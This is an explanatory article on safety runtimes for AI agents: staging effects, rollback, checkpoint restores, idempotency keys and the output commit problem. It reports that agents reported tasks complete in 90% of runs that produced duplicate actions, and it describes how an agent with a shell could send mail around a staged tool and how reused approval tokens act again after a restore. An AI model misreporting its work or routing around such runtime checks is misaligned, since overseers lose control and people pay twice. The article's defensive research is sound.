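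The path shows that the message may contain the secret even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. A link is hard to trace when it runs only through the model, which may read a log and paraphrase it ten steps later. A runtime could link each message to everything the model has read, but it would then flag many harmless messages.

When the task ends, Cordon checks all of this together. Let E be the outgoing effects, W the local writes and D the local deletions. C is the set of current constraints, made up of what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what the operator's policy allows. Transaction T may commit only if

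valid(T, C) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D).

The task must satisfy the constraints, no message can have been sent yet, and Cordon must still be able to reverse the local changes. One rule forbids any path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another forbids untrusted input from leading to a change in a sensitive file. If a message needs approval, a person approves only that message to that destination, for a limited time.

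### If Cordon crashes during a commit

A commit takes several steps, so a crash may leave some files in place and others still in the shadow view. Before it starts, Cordon writes a commit manifest, which lists the files to change or delete, the waiting messages and proof that the transaction passed validation. After a restart, Cordon's next step depends on how far the transaction had progressed:

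| Last recorded state | Action after a restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that anything ran | Abort |
| Some commands had run | Ask a person to review, because Cordon can't tell how far they got |
| Validation in progress | Validate again |
| Manifest written, commit unfinished | Finish the commit if the files still match the manifest, or else roll back |

Cordon handles messages separately. Messages that were waiting continue to wait. Cordon resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it leaves the case for a person to check, which may delay a message but avoids a duplicate.

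### How well does Cordon stop risky tasks?

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. Every workflow contained one of five risks: a write to a sensitive file, the same kind of write hidden inside a command, a secret in a message, a disguised secret in an upload, or the deletion of many files. They compared Cordon with adapters modelled on existing defences, such as prompt filters, tool permissions, sandboxes and output scanners.

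| System | Stopped before commit | Found only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, an agent runs a routine helper script while investigating a problem with an online checkout. The script also adds a line to the computer's SSH settings, which control remote access. The tool call doesn't show this change, but the modified file appears in Cordon's shadow view, and Cordon blocks the change.

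The example shows a strength of staging, since Cordon can inspect what a command did instead of predicting its effects from its text. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues built the test suite themselves and its five risks closely match the rules that Cordon enforces. The 14 is a total across nine types of defence, each tested separately on only five cases, one for each risk. Operators usually combine a sandbox, permissions and an output scanner, and the total doesn't show how many of the 45 cases that combination would have stopped.

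Since every workflow was risky, the suite can't measure false alarms either. A system that blocked every task would also have scored 45. To test Cordon on harmless work, Chen and colleagues used parts of two standard benchmarks. The score on τ-bench was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it, and the score on Terminal-Bench was 100% both times. This suggests that Cordon seldom prevents ordinary tasks from succeeding.

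### Did tasks run faster under Cordon?

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon cut the mean task time by 24.6% to 27.9%. These figures leave out the time that tasks spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, the same 45 workflows look different:

| Approval policy | Mean task time | Change | Model calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | – | 162 |
| Approve everything | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
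| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |

Only the rejection policy saved time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Cordon ending risky tasks before the agent had completed the later steps. Time saved this way does not mean that the tasks were done faster. Early stops explain less well why the number of model calls fell most when every action was approved.

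The figures imply a wait of only 12 to 13 seconds per task under the policy that approved everything, whereas a real manager might take an hour to answer. Even without the wait, Cordon's own work made up 22% to 23% of the running time. Cordon would probably slow the agent down on harmless tasks, where there is no unsafe work to cut off, but the tests on those tasks compared only scores, not times.

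Rollback itself is fast. Chen and colleagues scripted five kinds of mistake, ran 15 trials and compared Cordon with three ways of using Git:

| Method | Median rollback | Median for the whole recovery | Leftover differences | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
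| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The whole recovery, including the failed step and a check that work can continue, took longer with Cordon than with Git. Cordon does much of its work before anything goes wrong, so it only has to discard the shadow view afterwards. A difference of 80 milliseconds matters little to an agent that spends seconds on each reply. The more important difference, shown in the last two columns, is that Git left untracked files behind or failed to restore file permissions, while Cordon avoided both problems.

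### Two systems that rely on a model's judgement

Atomix and Cordon commit by fixed rules. Two other systems ask a language model whether a step is good enough.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides a data-analysis task into small transactions. In each one, the agent explores the data without changing it, runs its analysis and checks the result. If the check fails, the system removes the failed attempt from both the files and the agent's memory, and the agent can retry up to twice. Removing the attempt from both avoids the mismatch between conversation and files that a partial restore can cause.

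Part of the check measures how much the agent's code depends on what it found in the data. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the code and assigns a probability pᵢ to each of its n tokens. Its confidence in the code is

exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n).

The system calculates this confidence twice, once with the agent's findings and once without them. If the findings barely change it, the agent probably wrote the code without using them, and the system triggers a retry. The check can miss code that uses the findings but draws the wrong conclusion. To catch such errors, Sun and colleagues add error messages and a language model's review.

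The system scored 74.6% on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same Qwen model. On the benchmark's environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory, which is direct evidence that removing failed attempts helps. But the tasks only involve analysing files, so the results don't show whether the design can hold back an email. The paper's definition of a transaction also covers outside actions, and calls for compensation where the system can't discard them.

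*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) assigns a trust level to every participant and every piece of information, with lower numbers meaning more trust. An agent may act on information at its own level. It may read less trusted information but not act on it, and it can't see more trusted information at all. Suppose an agent at level 2 visits a web page at level 3, where a pop-up offers a discount in exchange for the user's social security number. The agent can read the offer but can't accept it unless a separate verifier, also a language model, gives that information a more trusted level.

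SAFEFLOW also records each action in a write-ahead log and marks it complete afterwards. If an action fails, SAFEFLOW uses a dependency graph to identify which later steps to stop, roll back or replan. After a crash, it repeats the actions still marked incomplete. This is riskier than Cordon's rule, because a crash between sending an email and marking it complete can cause the email to be sent twice.

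On a benchmark of 332 deceptive screens that Li and colleagues made themselves, ten models took unsafe actions in 56% to 79% of cases without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. In 25 further scenarios, several agents had to share a resource. Models solved at most five of these without SAFEFLOW's locks and scheduling, and between 15 and 25 with them. Both results concern trust levels and locks, and neither isolates the effect of rollback.

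Mohammadi and colleagues ran their own tests with a lock and log modelled on SAFEFLOW's transaction features. This setup blocked every invalid message but performed poorly when faults and competing agents occurred together. Since they left out the trust levels and did not run the real system, the results are better evidence about a simple lock and log than about SAFEFLOW as a whole.

The four systems decide on different grounds:

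| System | What commits together | Main test before commit |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | One phase of an agent's work | Earlier work on the same resources has finished, and nothing the agent read has changed |
| Cordon | The whole task | The effects and their origins satisfy the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy |
| Agentic Transaction | One cycle of exploring, running and checking | A model finds that the evidence supports the result |
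| SAFEFLOW | One logged action | The source is trusted enough, or a model approves it |

Atomix would send the Slack message containing the secret if all earlier work on the channel was finished and no hook blocked it. Cordon would stop the message if it had recorded the secret's path from the logs. A runtime could use both tests by running Cordon's in Atomix's pre-commit hook.

### What the runtime has to trust

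Staging works only if every call passes through the runtime. If an agent has a staged email tool but also a shell that can reach a mail server, it can send the message from the shell, and the runtime can't hold it back. Cordon reduces this risk by running commands in a sandbox with the network switched off by default. It also either rejects tools that lack a description of what they touch or records them as breaches of the boundary. Chen and colleagues accept that plugins with hidden effects may still fall outside Cordon's control. An operator should also keep the mail password out of the agent's reach, so that only the runtime can send email.

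The runtime also has to trust what each adapter says about its tool. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced mistakes into Atomix's adapters on purpose and ran 200 trials with each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Contradictory changes | Irreversible effects that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Lists too many resources | 0 | 0 |
| Lists too few resources | 66 | 0 |
| Gives the wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
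| Has no compensation | 0 | 35 |

Atomix raised an alert for the missing compensation but could not detect the wrong class or the incomplete list. The orchestrator can cause the same kind of damage. When it advanced frontiers too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when it never advanced them, all 200 waited.

A release can be incomplete even when the adapters are correct, because a transaction with several irreversible effects has to send them one at a time and may fail partway through.

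The cautious mistakes in this table are the safer ones. Listing too many resources only makes agents wait, and wrongly marking a tool irreversible only delays the tool's reply. A developer who isn't sure how a tool behaves should therefore list every resource it might touch and hold its effects until commit, then relax either setting after testing the tool.

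## What goes wrong when a restored agent runs again?

The runtime may return the agent to an earlier checkpoint after an effect has become final, either because of a crash or because a user wants to try something else. The agent then has no record of its actions after the checkpoint, so it may repeat them.

### The second payment

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, use the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob:

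1. The runtime saves a checkpoint.
2. The model writes a transfer request with a new random identifier, which serves as the idempotency key. The bank sends $500.
3. The agent crashes at its next step.
4. The runtime restores the checkpoint, so the conversation now ends before the transfer.
5. The model writes the transfer request again, with a different random identifier.
6. The bank has never seen this identifier, so it sends another $500.

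Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two valid payments with different references.

An ordinary payment program avoids paying twice by saving the key before it sends the request, or by calculating it from something that doesn't change, such as an invoice number. After a crash, the program sends the same key again, and the bank returns the first result. A program that drew a new random key after every restart would also pay twice. An agent's model may write the key itself, and the restore then removes that key from the conversation.

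Repeating the idempotency key is not enough if the rest of the request changes. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses a simulated billing service, modelled on the payment company Stripe, that rejects a repeated key if the other inputs differ. This prevents a double payment, but a restored agent would get an error about a payment that isn't in its conversation history.

How much an agent repeats depends on when the runtime saves checkpoints. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph saves one after each round of scheduled operations. After a restore, it reruns everything after that checkpoint, including model and tool calls. CrewAI, another agent framework, saves a checkpoint by default when a task finishes, and it skips finished tasks after a restore. But if an agent pays a bill during a task and crashes before the task finishes, no checkpoint includes the payment, and the task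 starts again.

### Why temperature zero does not prevent it

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes the common assumption that temperature zero and a fixed random seed are enough to make results repeatable.

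The assumption fails because the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model provider's server handles many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can affect how it carries out the arithmetic. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so one changed token can lead to a different tool call, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains. A random identifier is probably the worst case, because the scores of the possible digits are likely to be close.

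Providers can make the arithmetic repeatable, but doing so slows their servers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server's total output fell by 56% when only one of the 11 requests it was handling at once needed repeatable output. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why providers mostly limit the technique to debugging and verification.

Even if the model's arithmetic were repeatable, a restored agent might not make the same request, because the model's input can also change. The agent may see a later time, a new email or a different search result. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing.

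### Ten duplicates in ten trials

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested the double payment with Claude Code, running on Qwen3-32B, a small open model. They placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, which went to a simulated bank that used identifiers to detect duplicates. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

This shows that a restore can reliably cause a duplicate, but not how often that happens in practice, because the researchers chose where to put the checkpoint. They also tested only one model. A stronger model might check the account's recent transfers before paying, but the restored conversation gives it no particular reason to.

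The researchers also collected reports of problems with tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, and found at least 45. These six frameworks had the most:

| Framework | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when a workflow resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | The agent processes a repeated incoming message twice |
| CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice and sends its emails again |
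| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
| Google ADK | 4 | Outside state stays as it was after a rewind |
| Cursor | 4 | Undo also reverts the work of unrelated agents |

Some of the problems occur without a restore. For example, the repeated charges in n8n, a workflow tool, came from ordinary retries. The survey therefore supports the broader conclusion that none of the 12 frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that tools run again and said the framework's architecture makes this difficult to fix.

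Both Wu and colleagues and Zheng, Yang and colleagues show that people can also exploit restores deliberately.

### When a used permission comes back

A restore can also return a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's records, and the agent receives a single-use token, a signed code that proves the approval. The agent uses the token to delete the records. If the operator then restores a checkpoint taken after the approval but before the deletion, the agent has the token again but no record of having used it.

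Whether the token works a second time depends on the deletion service. A service that checks only the token's signature will accept it again, while one that keeps a record of used tokens can reject it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested both designs. The service that checked only signatures accepted the old token in both attempts, and the service that kept a record rejected it every time. There were very few trials, but the results follow directly from the designs.

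The record of used tokens must also survive the restore. Zheng, Yang and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. A single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot.

A restored agent can also rely on a test result that no longer applies to its files. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malicious code from a project, scans the clean files and records that they passed. If the runtime restores the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malicious version as verified. A runtime could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the scanned files with the result and checking that it matches the current files before release.

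### Can the agent check before it pays again?

An agent that suspects it has already paid can check the account for the payment. Li tested such checks with LIMBO, a set of simulated services that lose replies, delay requests or receive them twice. The tests cover failed calls rather than restores, but in both cases the agent does not know whether its earlier request took effect.

When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the original request was still on its way and the check found nothing. An operator could easily miss these mistakes, because agents in the main experiment reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had produced a duplicate.

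Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Imagine two cases that begin with the same timeout:

- The service never receives the request, so the agent has to send it again to finish the task.
- The request takes effect after a delay of δ.

Let λ be the time a completed change takes to show up in a check. Until time δ + λ, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the first case within time T must send its second request by time T. If δ > T + λ, the agent also sends that request in the second case, and both requests take effect.

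If the maximum delay is short and known, the agent can wait. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a runtime that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for up to an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs. Automatic idempotency keys raised that to 94%, and runs averaged 1.5 simulated minutes instead of 50. These delays matter for restores because a runtime may restore an agent right after a timeout, while the old request is still in transit.

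### Keys that the model does not write

The runtime can create the key instead of leaving it to the model. Li's results show why the key has to stay the same. In tests where every service accepted keys and the original request was still on its way, agents sent requests again in three ways:

| Key on the second request | Requests | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on the first | 432 | 0% |
| First request had no key | 56 | 68% |
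| Model wrote a new key | 2 | 100% |

Li recommends that the runtime assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

To survive a restore, the key has to come from information that the restore doesn't change. The runtime could calculate it as

key = hash(task identifier, action, invoice number)

where a hash is a function that turns the same inputs into the same short code every time. The choice of inputs matters. If the runtime uses the step number instead of the invoice number, a restored agent that takes a different route may pay a different bill under the old key. If it uses only the recipient and the amount, two genuine $500 payments to Bob get the same key, and the bank ignores the second. The booking identifier in Restate's example survives a restore because it comes with the client's request.

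However, not every service accepts keys. In the standard version of LIMBO, only two of the 11 kinds of action that need this protection accept one, and Li thinks many real services are no better.

### Returning recorded results

A runtime can also avoid repeating a call by saving its result. Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and Restate, save results in a journal that survives a crash. When the program restarts, the engine goes through the program's steps again. If a step has a saved result, the engine returns that result instead of running the step. Normal execution resumes at the first step without a saved result.

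Restate's booking example applies this to calls to the model as well as to the bookings. After a crash, the engine can therefore return the model's earlier reply, including any key in it, instead of asking for a new one. This helps if the crash comes after the bank has made a payment but before the engine has recorded the result. The engine has to resend the payment, but it can use the same request and key.

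*AgentSPEX* (2026) describes a similar runtime for agents that saves a checkpoint after each step and skips completed steps when it resumes. It can also return recorded results for a chosen number of steps and then let the agent continue live. A developer can use this to see how a changed prompt affects later steps while the earlier ones stay the same.

Recorded results work well for crash recovery, where the agent should carry on as before. They work less well when a user goes back so the model can change a poor choice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues point out that durable execution engines rely on the program making the same requests when it runs again. If the model chooses another supplier, the recorded result of the first purchase doesn't match the new request.

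### Replay or a new branch

ACRFence is a design that covers both situations. It places a program between the agent and its tools, which logs every irreversible call with its inputs. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards details that usually change between runs, such as identifiers and times, and looks at those that show what the agent intends, such as the amount and the recipient. In the examples above, it would respond as follows:

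| Call after the restore | Response |
|---|---|
| Send $500 to Bob, with a new identifier | Return the recorded reply without contacting the bank |
| Send $500 to Carol | Block the call, show the earlier payment and require an explicit new branch |
| Delete records with a used token | Tell the agent that the token has been used |

The new branch makes the change of plan deliberate, but Bob still has the $500. If he should not have received it, the runtime also needs a compensation.

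Zheng, Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in experiments but did not build or evaluate ACRFence, their proposed defence. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived. Suppose Bob has sent two invoices for $500 each. The model may mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first, and ACRFence would then return the old receipt and leave the second invoice unpaid.

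### Calculating whether a restore is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this judgement with an exact calculation. Its checker works from a record that the agent can't change. The record includes the ways the task may finish, the calls each one needs, and everything the runtime has already authorised.

In their main example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget (r), saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval (a), pays supplier L or supplier R (p_L or p_R) and authorises shipment (s). The school's policy allows only two complete sequences, along with any beginning of either:

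r a p_L s

r a p_R s

Suppose the agent has authorised the payment to R and then asks to restore the checkpoint so that it can consider L. The restored workflow contains the approval call again. The record shows that it is the same action as the original call, so the runtime reuses the first approval instead of requesting another. But the payment to R also remains in the record, so paying L would produce r a p_R p_L, which the policy forbids. No permitted sequence now ends with a purchase from L, so the checker rejects the restore.

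In general, the checker accepts a restore, fork or merge if it can find a set of complete sequences that meets three conditions:

1. The set preserves every required result, except those that the task has already achieved or that the responsible authority has agreed to drop.
2. Every sequence obeys the policy at each step.
3. Whatever steps the runtime has allowed so far, every result that is still possible can still be completed.

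To find this set, the checker starts with B₀, the set of all complete sequences that obey the policy, each labelled with the result it achieves. It then removes sequences in rounds. A sequence y stays in Bᵢ₊₁ only if, after every beginning of y, each result that is still possible has a completion in Bᵢ. The checker stops when a round removes nothing. If any sequences remain, they form the largest safe set, and the runtime permits exactly those. If none remain, the checker rejects the change and returns the list of removals as a proof.

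The third condition can rule out two plans that are each safe alone. Suppose a software team must keep two kinds of release available. A normal release requires approval, then deployment, and an emergency release requires deployment, then a report. The policy permits no other sequences.

| Round | Sequence removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deploy, report | After deployment, a normal release could finish only with a late approval, which the policy forbids |
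| 2 | Approve, deploy | At the start, the emergency release must still be possible, but round 1 removed its only sequence |

Nothing remains, so the checker rejects the combined workflow. A runtime that allowed deployment first could block the normal release, and one that required approval first would block the emergency release.

Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to carry it out exists, and that any exact checker needs information about which calls refer to the same action. Two calls to "approve purchase" may concern one purchase or two, and the tool's name and the text of the call aren't enough to determine which. ACRFence's language model would have to infer this link, whereas the exact checker requires the runtime to record it in advance.

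They verified the core of the theory with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved other parts by hand. All 19 of their tests passed. Their checker took at most 53 milliseconds to accept a change with up to 128 possible results, and at most 6 milliseconds to reject one. Calls that can run in any order are harder, because the checker lists every order. Listing the 720 possible orders of six independent calls took about 50 milliseconds, and ten calls have more than 3.6 million orders.

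None of these tests involved a live agent or a real service. The method also requires somebody to register the workflow beforehand, and the registration check rejects workflows in which an agent could keep making new tool calls indefinitely. The method therefore suits a purchasing process better than open-ended programming or research. Even in a purchasing process, the guarantee covers only what the runtime authorises. If the network delivers an authorised payment request twice, the bank still needs an idempotency key to recognise the duplicate.

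## What can rollback not restore?

A runtime that prevents duplicate payments can still send a payment to the wrong person, and restoring a checkpoint won't bring the money back. Researchers studied this limit in networks of computers long before language-model agents existed, focusing mainly on computers that crash after sending something out.

### The output commit problem

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a system as a set of programs that exchange messages. It treats everything outside the system as one more program, which can't roll back or take part in recovery. Its examples are a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has given to a customer.

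Their argument has three steps:

1. After a crash, the system's state must be consistent with what outsiders have already seen.
2. Outsiders keep whatever output they have received.
3. Before sending an output, the system must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends it, whatever fails later.

This is the output commit problem, a term that Elnozahy and colleagues take from a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives an example with two computers that save their incoming messages in the background while they work. Computer B has a line to print that depends on a message from computer A. B has saved that message, but A produced it after reading another message that A has not saved yet. If A crashed now, it would lose the unsaved message, and B's line would depend on something that no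 longer existed. B therefore waits to print the line until A has saved the message.

Holding output back delays it and adds work for the system. Programs that rely on coordinated checkpoints alone must complete a new checkpoint of the whole system before any output can leave. A system that also logs every unpredictable event can avoid this checkpoint, because it can replay the events after a crash and arrive at the same state. Elnozahy and colleagues consider checkpoints alone a poor choice for programs that often deal with the outside world, since a restored program may behave differently. Agents fit this description well. In their work on ACRFence, Zheng and colleagues identify the output commit problem as the reason restoring an agent can't undo its external effects.

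Rollback can also lose input. If a client answers an agent's question and the runtime then restores a checkpoint from before the answer, the client won't know to resend the answer. The usual remedy is to save each input before the program acts on it.

### Why mistakes are harder than crashes

The solution for crashes ensures that the system never has to roll back past an output such as an email, because the runtime can confirm that it has saved everything the email depends on. But when an agent has made a mistake, the operator wants to roll back past the output, and the runtime can't confirm that nobody will find an error in the email later.

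The operator therefore has to choose a point after which the runtime no longer promises to undo an action. The operator can delay the output, which gives people more time to find a mistake, or allow only outputs that have a compensation, such as a refundable booking. The operator can also accept the risk. If an agent detects a failure in a hospital's computer system at 3 a.m., it should probably alert an engineer at once, because a false alarm does less harm than a late alert.

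### Messages that people have read

Deleting a message removes a stored copy. It doesn't remove what the reader learned, or any copies the reader has forwarded.

Some disclosures do less lasting harm than others. If an agent posts a password in a public channel, the operator can compensate by changing the password, but this only prevents later use of the old one. Anyone who used it before the change may have copied files or created another account, so the operator also has to check what happened in that period. A patient's diagnosis has no equivalent of a password change, because the information stays true and sensitive.

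### What others do before a cancellation

A booking that an agent later cancels is real while it lasts. Suppose a hotel has one room left:

| Time | Event | Rooms left |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts planning a trip | 1 |
| 10:05 | The agent books the room | 0 |
| 10:10 | The hotel turns away another guest, who pays $80 more elsewhere | 0 |
| 10:20 | The agent cancels, and the hotel charges no fee | 1 |

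The hotel has as many free rooms at 10:20 as it had at 10:00, and the agent's client has lost nothing. The other guest is $80 worse off, but neither the agent's log nor the refund reflects that loss.

Atomix can make its own agents wait until a booking is final, but outsiders see the booking immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. The harm grows with the time between booking and cancelling, which is a reason to book scarce items late in a task.

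If an agent's actions have affected other agents under the same operator, the runtime can roll those agents back too, but the rollback may spread. If agent B has used agent A's figures in a forecast for agent C, rolling back A means rolling back B, which invalidates C's copy of the forecast. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how this chain, called the domino effect, can force every program back to the beginning if each saves checkpoints on its own schedule. Coordinating the checkpoints prevents this, but only among programs that the operator controls. Rollback cannot retract a forecast that C has already emailed to a customer.

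### When only one of two actions succeeds

Staging can hold several irreversible effects until the whole transaction is ready, but the runtime still has to release them one at a time. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its office. The agent prepares a letter ending the old lease and a bank transfer for the non-refundable deposit on the new office. The transaction commits and the runtime sends the letter, but the bank then rejects the transfer. Another tenant takes the new office, and the company has already given up the old one.

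Two-phase commit would prevent this, because both services would have to guarantee that they could go ahead before either acted. If the bank refused, the letter would not be sent.

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web interfaces, mail servers and file operations can't guarantee an action and then wait for a coordinator's approval before carrying it out. A typical mail server has a command to send a message, but none that guarantees the message will be sent later if the coordinator approves.

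Companies also have a commercial reason not to offer such promises. A service that has promised to commit can't withdraw, even if the coordinator crashes and stays offline for a day. A hotel, for example, would have to keep a room empty until a stranger's software confirmed or cancelled the booking.

Without two-phase commit, the runtime can still limit the damage. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not. Releasing effects in a safer order also helps. If the runtime had sent the deposit first and the letter had failed, the company would have paid rent on two offices for a while, which is better than having none, and could have sent the letter again the next day. A developer can often find such an order by asking, for each effect, what would happen if it were the only one to succeed.

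### Changes made after the mistake

Rollback can also do damage inside the system if somebody has changed the same file or database since the agent's mistake.

Suppose a shop keeps its information for customers in a text file. At 10:00 the runtime saves a copy. At 10:05 an agent wrongly changes the closing time, and at 10:20 a colleague correctly extends the refund period in another paragraph. At 10:30 the operator notices the wrong closing time and wants to undo the agent's edit.

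| Line | Saved copy (10:00) | After the agent (10:05) | After the colleague (10:20) | Result of restoring the copy | Result of a three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time | 5 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Refund period | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |

Restoring the copy corrects the closing time but erases the colleague's work. A three-way merge avoids this by comparing three versions of each line: the saved copy (S), the file just after the agent's edit (A) and the current file (C). It applies these rules:

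- If C = A, nobody has changed the line since the agent's edit, so use S.
- If S = A, the agent didn't change the line, so keep C.
- If C = S, somebody has already undone the agent's change, so keep C.
- If all three differ, ask a person.

The closing time is still 4 p.m., as the agent left it, so the merge restores 5 p.m. from the saved copy. The agent didn't change the refund period from 30 days, so the merge keeps the colleague's 60 days. If the colleague had instead changed the closing time from 4 p.m. to 4:30, the saved, agent-edited and current versions of that line would all differ. The software couldn't tell whether the colleague wanted 4:30 or was only adjusting the agent's mistake. To use these rules, the runtime needs a copy from after the agent's edit as well as one from before it.

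Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and a three-way merge. They used four versions of a text file, with different character sets and line endings, in four situations, which gave 48 observations. All four files gave the same result each time:

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
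|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Undoes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| No saved copy | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed |

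When either careful method leaves the file alone, the agent's mistake stays until a person deals with it. That is usually better than silently deleting a colleague's work, but the operator needs to know that the undo did not happen.

The experiment shows how the methods behave but does not measure how often each situation occurs. Waghmare and Sufi also made the later edits before the undo began, so they did not test what happens when somebody saves a change after the software has checked the file and before it writes the old version back. This could happen on a busy system.

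A merge can also produce a file that is wrong even though no lines conflict. If the colleague had added "Phone support continues for an hour after closing, until 5 p.m.", undoing the agent's edit would change the closing time back to 5 p.m. but leave that sentence as it was. The merge compares text and doesn't track which sentences depend on each other.

### Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo on six tools for Git and SQLite, a database system that keeps a whole database in one file. They ran 16 scenarios with two texts each, and repeating all 32 observations gave identical results. The table shows the most informative scenarios. In Git, staging a change means selecting it for the next commit, and a soft reset moves the project's history back without altering the files.

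| Agent's action | Undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary commit | Soft reset | Everything measured returns |
| Makes a commit that completes a merge | Soft reset | The files return, but Git's record of the merge does not |
| Makes a commit, and a contributor then makes another | Soft reset by one commit | The contributor's commit leaves the history, and the agent's stays |
| Unstages a file that also has newer, unstaged edits | Stage the file again | Git stages the newer edits too |
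| Creates a table | Delete the table | Everything measured returns |
| Creates a table that numbers its rows automatically | Delete the table | An empty internal table remains |
| Creates a table, and somebody then adds a row | Delete the table | The database matches its original state, but the new row is gone |
| Updates a row | Ask the database to roll back | Nothing happens, because the tool has already committed the update |

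Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists the Git commit tool as restorable, but merge commits are an exception. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps files that identify the branch being merged. Committing removes those files, and the soft reset does not restore them. If the user then commits again, Git creates an ordinary commit with no record that the two branches were combined. Testing the undo only on ordinary commits would not reveal this problem.

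The leftover table is less serious, since most users would never notice it. SQLite creates an internal table, sqlite_sequence, to track automatic row numbers, and keeps it after the user's table is gone. The database is not exactly as it was, so the registry lists table creation as compensable rather than restorable.

A test of rollback should check that the agent's change is gone and that every legitimate later change is still there. Comparing the result with the original state is not enough, as the contributor's commit and the added row show. With the added row, the undo passes that comparison because it has destroyed somebody's work.

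Simple guards protected the later work in these tests. Before resetting Git, the software checked that the agent's commit was still the latest one. For a database row, it made the undo conditional on the value that the agent had written. Suppose an agent changes the price of product 7 from $20 to $2. The undo is then:

set the price to $20 where the product is 7 and the price is $2

If a colleague has since changed the price to $22, no row matches the undo's condition and the $22 stays. In the tests, later edits to other rows also survived. But if a colleague reviewed the price and deliberately kept it at $2 for a sale, the undo would still change it to $20, because the value alone doesn't show that anyone chose to keep it.

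### A draft in a closed browser tab

Some local state disappears because nobody saved it. For example, an agent might close a browser tab in which a person has half-written a message. Waghmare and Sufi tested five kinds of editor in three browsers to see whether the text would come back. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated every case.

| How the page handles the draft | Open the page again, any browser | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
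|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Text box that uses storage tied to the tab | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Full text | Full text | Full text |
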